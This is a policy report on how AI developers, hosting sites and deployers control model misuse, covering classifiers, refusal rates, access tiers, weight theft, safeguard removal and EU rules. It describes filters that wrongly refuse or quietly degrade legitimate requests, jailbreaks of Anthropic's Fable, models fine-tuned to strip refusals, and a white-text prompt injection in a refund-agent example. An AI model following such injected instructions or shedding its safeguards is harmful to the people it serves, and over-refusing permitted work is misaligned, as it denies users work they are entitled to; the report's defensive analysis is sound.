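The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the older filters' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older filters cost about as much as those of 2025, the new ones would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model.

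The improvement in refusals is smaller than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. The older design refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of it, and the 0.38% figure rests on about 19 conversations. The 0.05% includes any truly harmful requests, so the share of wrongful refusals is lower still. Even so, at a rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

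The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, they would have found one or two, so the apparent improvement could be luck. None of the paid attackers got all eight answers from either design, but experts outside the paid programme did so against the earlier one, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Disguising requests can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two of the disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, although a cleverer disguise might reduce it less.

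Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, which makes it easier to keep wrongful refusals rare. This is harder in cybersecurity and general biology, where ordinary users ask many more questions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, judging that misuse could be catastrophic and that the block would let everyone else have the model sooner. For cybersecurity, it set what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Widening the margin stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests from programmers.

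Anthropic has since narrowed these blocks. By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, its biology filters stopped harmless medical and elementary biology questions 85% less often than at the launch of Fable 5. Users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters, partly because the company had decided to let Fable look for flaws in software, while still blocking requests to write exploits for them. A lower refusal rate can therefore mean that a filter has become more accurate or that the developer has decided to allow more.

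Users also need to know when a filter has affected their answer. Fable normally shows a notice and passes a blocked request to a less capable model. But Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's restrictions, which affected AI researchers, weakened answers without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would apply to about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or notify them that it won't. A hidden safeguard could also cause a company that builds a product on the model to spend days looking for a fault in its own software.

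### Account checks and misuse monitoring

A filter checks one conversation at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company running a model as a service can also look for patterns across many accounts and weeks of use.

A developer can ban accounts that use its model for influence campaigns. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations, the cybersecurity news outlet The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets.

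The operator of the service can see the requests that produce such articles and forged documents, and can check whether accounts that claim to belong to different people are doing the same work. An editor who received one of those articles would have seen a journalist offering an ordinary piece, and a reader of the leaked documents would have seen only the finished forgery. Most of the individual requests may look harmless, since journalists and researchers also ask for help with articles.

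OpenAI's monitoring and bans had limits too. OpenAI banned the operators after they had used the service, and some of the Russian claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The operators could also open new accounts or move to an open-weight model. OpenAI could see what people wrote with ChatGPT but had to look elsewhere to learn where the text appeared and whether anyone believed it. The comments that the Iranian operators posted on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

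Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records of what customers do, which many businesses do not want. A hospital may be unwilling to leave patient details on an AI company's servers, where the company's staff could inspect them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began to address this by keeping the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. This protects privacy better, but it relies on a business to investigate its own employees, and it could make it harder for Anthropic to notice the same suspicious pattern at several customers.

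Identity checks at sign-up make bans more effective, because a banned user cannot easily register again under another identity. They also put off legitimate users and can be hard to do quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from both models.

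### Access tiers and staged release

Developers can offer different customers different versions of a model. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that do useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

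If a Fable user asks for help building an exploit, a classifier should catch the request and pass it to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. The same happens to many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, and an Anthropic help page advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for their research. A drug company that needs the full model can apply through the life sciences programme. In Anthropic's description of that programme for Mythos 5.1, approval relaxed the safeguards on professional biology research but left all the others in place, including those against hacking.

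Tiers deal with a problem that a better classifier could not solve. A bank may hire someone to try to break into its network, and that person's requests may be identical to a thief's. Without tiers, Anthropic would have to refuse both people or help both. Anthropic says such cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Requests usually lack that information, but a company can check it once, when a customer applies.

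Access tiers require the developer to pay staff to vet applicants, and they leave honest users who do not qualify with a weaker tool. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic worked with the US government on admitting others, so a European hospital's security team could not use it even with good reasons. Even after vetting, an employee of a genuine organisation may misuse the model, or a criminal may steal a password, so the developer has to keep monitoring its approved customers.

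The developer of an open-weight model can stagger access by offering the model through its own services first, but once it releases the weights it can no longer give different users different levels of access. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and expected to publish them about two weeks after launch. Two weeks gives a developer some time to watch how people use the model on its own servers, as Partnership on AI recommends, and perhaps to fix a flaw. But that is too short to learn much about rare or slow kinds of misuse, and attackers who plan to remove the safeguards can wait for the weights.

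### Protecting the weights

All the controls on a closed model depend on nobody else having its weights. Someone who stole the weights would have the same freedom as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, but the developer would not have prepared the model to be used that freely.

A model's weights are a file that a thief can copy. At one byte per parameter, a three-trillion-parameter model, roughly the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about three terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers can encrypt the file, restrict access to very few employees, and log every attempt to access it. They can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, so that theft takes longer and staff are more likely to notice it. These precautions slow down the company's own researchers, who need to work with the weights every day, and a determined state may still get in through an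 employee or a supplier.

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic says some groups do this on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts. The copy may be less capable, and it may have none of the original safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one common technique for extracting the model's reasoning, and it expected the change to break a small number of customers' software.

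### Correcting or withdrawing a model

If a safeguard fails after release, a developer that controls access can repair it for all customers at once. It can also switch the model off. Anthropic did both in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. The company spent the next two weeks training a classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July. With the new classifier, Fable's safeguards also interrupted harmless programming work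 more often.

The 19 days without the model probably did not make anyone safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Fable would therefore have given an attacker little beyond what was already available. But the government had to act before those tests were complete, and it could not know whether the same trick would give access to more dangerous abilities.

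Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Its draft scale runs from 0 to 4, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The same output therefore scores lower as other tools catch up, which is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond. But a whole industry can gradually become more dangerous without any one jailbreak scoring highly, because each developer can point out that its rivals' models do the same.

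Withdrawing a model is also much more disruptive once customers depend on it. A hospital whose AI scribe stopped working overnight would need another way to write its notes, so a developer has to weigh the harm from a faulty model against the harm from suddenly withdrawing it. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can do little beyond publishing a corrected version and asking them to use it.

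### The limits of the developer's control

No developer can foresee every use of its model, so people will keep finding uses that fall outside the subjects it chose in advance for its classifiers to recognise. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, do not cover fraud unless it involves malicious software or something similar. Separate filters cover some related subjects, and the rest are open to anyone. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to find the serious ones before criminals do.

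The lack of context is harder to fix when the developer sells to other businesses. Access tiers help if the approved customer is also the user. But a software company may build a product on the model and pass on requests from thousands of its own customers, whom the developer has not checked. Only the software company can know whether a request came from a bank's security team or from someone who just signed up with a false name.

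Developers also have commercial reasons to release models early and make them easy to use. Cunningham and colleagues say that the 2025 classifiers worked well against jailbreaks, but that the computing they required and their refusal rate limited how far the company could deploy them. Filters that need less computing therefore improve safety, because a developer is more likely to keep them switched on. Customers' complaints can improve safety too when they lead to more accurate filters, as with Fable's biology blocks. But complaints can also lead a developer to accept more risk, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

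Competition puts developers that limit their models at a disadvantage. Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability, but still planned to publish the weights of a model that scored more than twice as high on the hacking test as its previous one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. A company can loosen a voluntary limit when a rival releases something better. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such regulation would also protect Anthropic from losing customers to competitors that spend less on safeguards.

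## When others modify the model or hold its weights

A developer tests the model it trained, but many people use a version that somebody else has changed. These changes are usually useful. A vendor of medical scribe software might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it learns doctors' abbreviations, and a bank might connect one to its own records. But changes can also make a model more dangerous, sometimes without the downstream developer noticing. If the original developer has published the weights, it can't see or undo the changes.

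### How modifications raise the risk

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which training on common, harmless datasets made models less safe, whether the researchers had downloaded the weights or worked through the developer's API. A scribe vendor would probably miss this, because it would test its new version on drug names and summaries and have no reason to check whether the model had become more willing to discuss nerve agents. The original developer runs that kind of test, but not on the vendor's version.

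Other people remove safeguards on purpose, which costs very little compared with training a model and leaves most of its abilities intact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. The clearest evidence of serious harm is that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. There is less evidence of harm from modified language models. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification led to the harm and reporters rarely look into whether anyone had modified the model.

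A modification can also add abilities. In a study that Williams and colleagues draw on, Davidson and colleagues examined ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A model that its developer finds too weak to be dangerous may therefore be dangerous a year later, after others have modified it.

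Closed models are also vulnerable to harmful modification. One research team covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's API to act on harmful instructions. But a developer that discovers such a change can close the account and delete the modified model.

### What survives the release of the weights

Publishing the weights ends some of the developer's measures and leaves others partly working.

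| Measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Still limits what the model knows, though users can supply the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Works in unaltered copies, but others can train the refusals away |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The results still inform others, but the developer can no longer respond by restricting access |
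| Filters on requests and replies | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Account checks, monitoring and access tiers | End, except on the developer's own service |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone use it |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026 with strong hacking skills, had several of these measures. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the refusal training is certain to come with the model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September with its restrictions removed, the model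 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Anthropic sells a closed competitor and has an interest in this result, but the result fits what independent researchers have found with other models.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to train away, and often report that their methods withstand thousands of rounds of hostile training. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked these methods, even the best lasted only several hundred rounds. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Even thousands of rounds may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main obstacle might be finding suitable training material.

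Measures that are easy to remove can still prevent accidents. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) see value in releasing filters alongside the weights, although anyone can switch them off. A scribe vendor wouldn't want to switch them off, and can use them as a starting point for its own safety system. The filters may also deter an attacker with little skill.

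### Testing the most dangerous version

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can modify a copy to make it as harmful as possible, as an attacker might after release, and measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should use this worst version to judge whether the model is safe to release. They also advise developers to set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no later control will make up for a mistake.

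OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well.

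These results suggest that the release probably gave attackers little that was new, since similar models were already available to download. But it also let the public freely alter a model almost as knowledgeable as one that OpenAI kept under its own control. Tse and colleagues accept comparison with existing models as a way to measure added risk, but warn that small increases can build up over many releases even if each looks acceptable.

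Few developers have published tests of this kind. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of such tests for only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss. A test covers only the methods the testers thought of, and a safeguard that resists one method may fail against another. Better techniques may later draw more capability out of the same weights, and the developer cannot take back weights it has released.

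Deciding what to do about a bad test result is harder. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying release to safety criteria that others can test, and barring developers from releasing a model at all if they cannot do so safely. Tse and colleagues propose full release for low-risk models, restricted or gradual release for riskier ones, and suspension for those that cross a red line. Some of Tse's team work for Z.ai, which publishes powerful open-weight models as part of its business. Under either scheme, a developer that grades its own tests has a reason to grade them leniently.

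### Staged release and licences

Z.ai held back the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then published the weights under the MIT licence. By early October, somebody had uploaded a version without safeguards and was advertising it for cyberattacks. The delay gave defenders a short head start but did not make the safeguards harder to remove.

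The lag between closed and open-weight models may give defenders time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed developer lets security teams use a new ability first, they may have about half a year to repair their software before anyone can download a similar model. They would have had longer through most of 2025, when the gap was six to ten months.

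A licence costs the developer almost nothing, but its effect depends on who receives the model. The MIT licence permits nearly any use. A stricter licence could forbid cyberattacks. A scribe vendor would probably obey it to avoid a lawsuit, but a criminal would ignore it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified copy, so even an honest company may never learn about them.

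EU law gives developers a reason to choose their terms carefully. The European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines on providers of general-purpose models that developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model. A developer that bans commercial use would lose the exemption, but one that only sets proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant danger to public safety would keep it.

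### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result, so most people who want a model without safeguards can download one instead of making it. Hosting sites can interrupt this distribution, and Tse and colleagues count them, together with deployers, as the main remaining means of control after release.

In July 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In October it took down the version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up. The company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not the others.

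The policy is hard to apply because security professionals and researchers also use models that never refuse, so such a model is not necessarily designed for crime. If Hugging Face judged models by their labels, uploaders could choose blander labels. Hugging Face would then have to test the models, and Williams and colleagues put the number on the site at more than 900,000. Casper and colleagues describe testing on this scale as an unsolved problem, especially when the tests involve modifying each model.

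Taking a model down also leaves existing copies in use, and determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, sees a difference between criminals doing this themselves and someone offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. A takedown is therefore likely to stop more casual attackers than professional ones, which may be worthwhile because casual attackers need the most help.

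The law does not clearly give hosting sites this job. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that stores it. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosting companies need their own rules. Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia makes the question more pressing, because Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells the chips that run them, so it benefits when more people use these models.

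Cloud companies have more influence over the largest models than over smaller ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. An attacker without suitable machines has to rent them, and the cloud company can check the customer's identity and end the service. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But some of those groups own their machines, and smaller models can run on a personal computer. Closer monitoring by cloud companies would also intrude on customers such as a hospital that rents a server to keep its patient data private.

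Governments could try to use trade law at these points of control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The published file is a poor chokepoint because people in many countries may have copied it within hours.

### The benefits of open weights

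Publishing weights also reduces some risks. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, which an API does not normally show, and can check the developer's claims without asking permission. Z.ai released an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the US testing centre CAISI had published by 8 July, described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. Anyone with the right equipment could repeat such tests on the same weights, whereas a closed model may change between tests.

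Open weights also help new companies compete. The American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It then published Inkling's weights and offered customers a service for fine-tuning the model. With more suppliers, a hospital depends less on any one company's prices and decisions. But Tse and colleagues point out that many products built on the same open-weight model may share its flaws, and a correction reaches only those who install it.

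Local control matters most to organisations that hold sensitive data or have unusual needs. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records on its own machines and adapt an open-weight model to a language that large developers neglect. Nobody outside can switch off its copy. This permanence lets criminals keep dangerous models, but it also protects honest users from losing good ones. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, every customer lost access, whereas a hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could have carried on.

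A government that restricts open-weight models may also lead people to download foreign ones instead. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable models are Chinese, and he wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* likewise calls safe open models public goods. The company is researching whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If that works, much of the conflict between openness and safety would disappear, though hacking will be a difficult case because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

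### Who should answer for a modified model

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that it is not settled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model and causes harm. The modifier made the harmful change, but the developer gave up control knowing that others could make such changes, and it was the last party able to prevent all of them at once. It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible for dangers it should have found by testing a worst-case version of the model, and the modifier for what it changed. A victim would still struggle to hold an anonymous modifier responsible.

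Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for lawmakers. One is to regulate the modifiers. An authority could then act directly against a company that had made a model dangerous, and honest companies would know what to check. But there are thousands of modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Inspecting every modifier would be expensive, and some would break the rules in the hope of never being inspected. Many would also know too little about the underlying model to comply, so the law would have to make the original developer share its documentation and test results. The cost of complying would be hardest on start-ups, and some might drop out, leaving the market to larger firms.

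Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to guard against modification. These companies are few and know their models best, and many already limit fine-tuning, monitor customers, and leave a margin in their tests for later improvements. They can enforce such limits on a closed model, but most are impractical for an open-weight model, where the developer's main duties would be to test thoroughly and decide whether to publish. This approach could hurt innovation in a different way, since a developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones or store customers' conversations for long periods. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids it to do itself.

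The least demanding approach is to issue voluntary guidance and rely on existing tort law. Courts deal only with the modifiers who cause harm, so the total number of modifiers matters less, and small firms avoid the cost of new rules. Guidance could advise a scribe vendor to choose a well-documented model and retest it after fine-tuning. However, many modifiers may never read the guidance. An injured patient may be unable to find out whether the fault came from the vendor's change or the original model, and courts adapt slowly. Compensation is also a weak deterrent if the harm would cost far more than the company owns.

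Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, placing duties on original developers when lawmakers regulate these models, and adding rules for modifiers only if evidence of harm justifies them. This order makes sense for closed models, because their developers can keep intervening after release. For open-weight models, it makes reducing risk depend almost entirely on one decision, which the developer makes before release while its competitors are also publishing models. So for open-weight models, outside checks on worst-case tests would be more valuable than further promises about what the developer will do later.

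### The EU's one-third rule

The EU regulates only the largest modifications. Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties, but the Act does not specify when. The Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

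In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $300 million on computing to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold for modifiers is then 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $100 million.

| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Approximate cost | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | 3 × 10²⁰ | 0.001% | $3,000 | No |
| Fine-tuning for medicine | 3 × 10²³ | 1% | $3 million | No |
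| Extensive retraining | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | $120 million | Yes |

A new provider normally has to document only its own changes. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and the new provider takes on the extra safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect systemic risk. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear who modified it. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

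If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, its threshold for a systemic-risk model is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the law presumes a model to be that capable. For other general-purpose models, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP. In the example, the substitute lowers the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would become a provider only if it did not know the original figure. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask the developer for that figure.

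The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Removing the model's refusals may be the most dangerous change in the table, yet it uses the least compute. Davidson and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can make a model much more capable while using under 1% of the original training compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

The Commission chose a compute threshold because a company can usually calculate its compute before it starts, but may discover a new danger only afterwards. The threshold is relative because larger models need more compute for the same amount of fine-tuning, so this treats large and small models more equally. The Commission also wants to spare most companies that adapt models, and admits that few modifications may currently meet its criterion. It expects more to meet it as companies spend more on modification, and says that its approach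 may change.

The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, which seems to leave room to treat a dangerous change as significant even if it takes little compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third mark. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company planning a risky modification that takes little compute can therefore expect to avoid a provider's duties, but cannot be certain.

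Williams and colleagues suggest a rule that relies less on compute and applies only to models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain in a dangerous skill. It would then have to register with an authority and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had added adequate protections. The rule would cover the $3,000 modification in the table. It would not cover the scribe vendor that weakened its model's refusals by accident and had no reason to suspect it, which would still need guidance on what to test.

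## What deployers can do

A deployer decides which job to give an AI system, which records and tools it can access, who checks its results, and when to switch it off. Deployers can make many of these decisions without knowing how the model works.

An online shop might use an AI agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds. A thief could send an email with a line in white text on a white background, telling the agent to pay out $900. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker puts instructions into material that a model reads as part of its work, hoping the model will follow them. Some of the shop's protections depend on the model ignoring the thief's instructions, while others work even if it follows them.

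### Whether to use AI, and which model

The shop may not need an agent. An ordinary program can check the courier's records and refund lost parcels, and nothing a customer writes in an email will change what it does. The shop could also have a model sort the emails and draft replies while staff make the payments. A hidden instruction could then spoil a draft, but could not move any money by itself. Both options save less labour than an agent would, so the shop has to weigh the extra labour against the likely losses from using an agent. Before it buys a system, it should decide how much loss it would accept, because the system will be harder to reject once the shop has paid for it.

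If the shop goes ahead, it can compare models using system cards, the reports in which developers describe their safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of work similar to what the shop plans. Agents worked in simulated email, sales and browsing software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, 3.4% of the time. A more capable model can be the worse choice for a particular job. Among OpenAI's previous models, GPT-5.6 Sol produced such outcomes 18.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 13.5%, although Sol scored higher than Terra on a test of clinical tasks.

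Developers choose which test results to publish, and the results are sometimes wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. Published scores are good enough to draw up a shortlist, but the shop should then try the shortlisted models on its own emails.

### Testing on local data and users

The shop could test the agent on 500 old emails for which staff already know the right outcome, without letting it pay anyone. The set should include difficult cases, such as unclear photographs, emails in other languages and hidden instructions. If the agent does well, the shop can give it a small share of new emails while staff approve every payment.

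If a test on 500 emails finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Statisticians often estimate this upper limit, with 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of cases tested. At that rate, a shop that receives 10,000 such emails a month could face 60 serious mistakes. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 cases without an error.

A test among colleagues who want a project to succeed can miss what strangers will try, so the results may not hold for other users. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and the business did much better in the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's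 headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Some of the best evidence on how many deployers test models locally comes from US hospitals. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, 1,696 hospitals, about 65% of those surveyed, used predictive models linked to their patient records. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked for bias, where a model works less well for some groups of patients. Healthcare Dive adds that hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to do both. Nong's team suggested that others might skip testing because of its cost, because they lack the technical skill or financial incentive, or because they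 believe nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*).

Testing became more common the following year. The US government's health technology office, ONC, found that the share of these hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and for bias from 44% to 57%. But *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the same 2024 survey, found that only 47% of hospitals with predictive models consistently tested for accuracy and bias and also monitored the models in use. A third did none of the three consistently. About half of the hospitals replied to the survey, and those that did described their own practices, so the true figures could be lower.

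These models were mostly not foundation models. A typical one estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, and the hospital can test it by waiting to see who returns. An AI scribe's note is harder to test, because someone has to compare it with what the doctor and patient said. A hospital that cannot test a risk score therefore probably cannot test a scribe. Yet 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks consistently already used generative AI, which produces text or images, in their record systems. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of all hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that 85% of these got at least some of it from suppliers other than the company that runs their record system.

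### Instructions, data and tools

The shop can tell its agent to refund only damaged or missing goods and to ignore any commands in customers' emails. These instructions help only if the model follows them, whereas a refund limit in the payment software applies whatever the model does.

| Protection | What enforces it | If a hidden instruction fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to resist hidden instructions | The model | The protection has failed |
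| Instruction to ask staff about unusual refunds | The model | The agent may not ask |
| Limit of $50 on refunds without approval | The payment software | The agent cannot pay more by itself |
| Staff approval above $50 | The payment software and staff | The payment waits, though staff may wrongly approve it |
| One refund per order, to the card that paid | The payment software | A thief cannot redirect someone else's refund |
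| Access only to the sender's own orders | The shop's database | The agent cannot reveal other customers' details |
| Limit of $2,000 a day on all automatic refunds | The payment software | Losses stop at $2,000 that day |

Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra failed to resist 0.21% of them, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the risk from repeated attempts. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at the same task would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% of the time against Sol. This is probably closer to the shop's situation, because a thief who fails can easily send another email.

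How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Newer models do better, but a deployer cannot assume that a figure from one setting holds in another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through the chat window, and a refund agent receives nearly all its work as outside content.

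Upgrading to a newer model may not improve everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Suppose a thief sends the shop 1,000 emails, and each has an independent 0.21% chance of fooling the agent, as in OpenAI's tests. The thief can expect about two successes and has an 88% chance of at least one. With a limit of $50 per refund, two successes cost the shop about $100. If the thief found wording that worked every time, the same emails would cost $50,000 without the daily limit, which would stop the losses at $2,000. The rule on orders would make the attack harder, since each refund would need a real purchase.

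Limits also cause problems. If a batch of kettles is faulty, honest customers might reach the $2,000 limit by lunchtime, and a thief could use it up to cause trouble. The shop would then need staff to handle the remaining requests.

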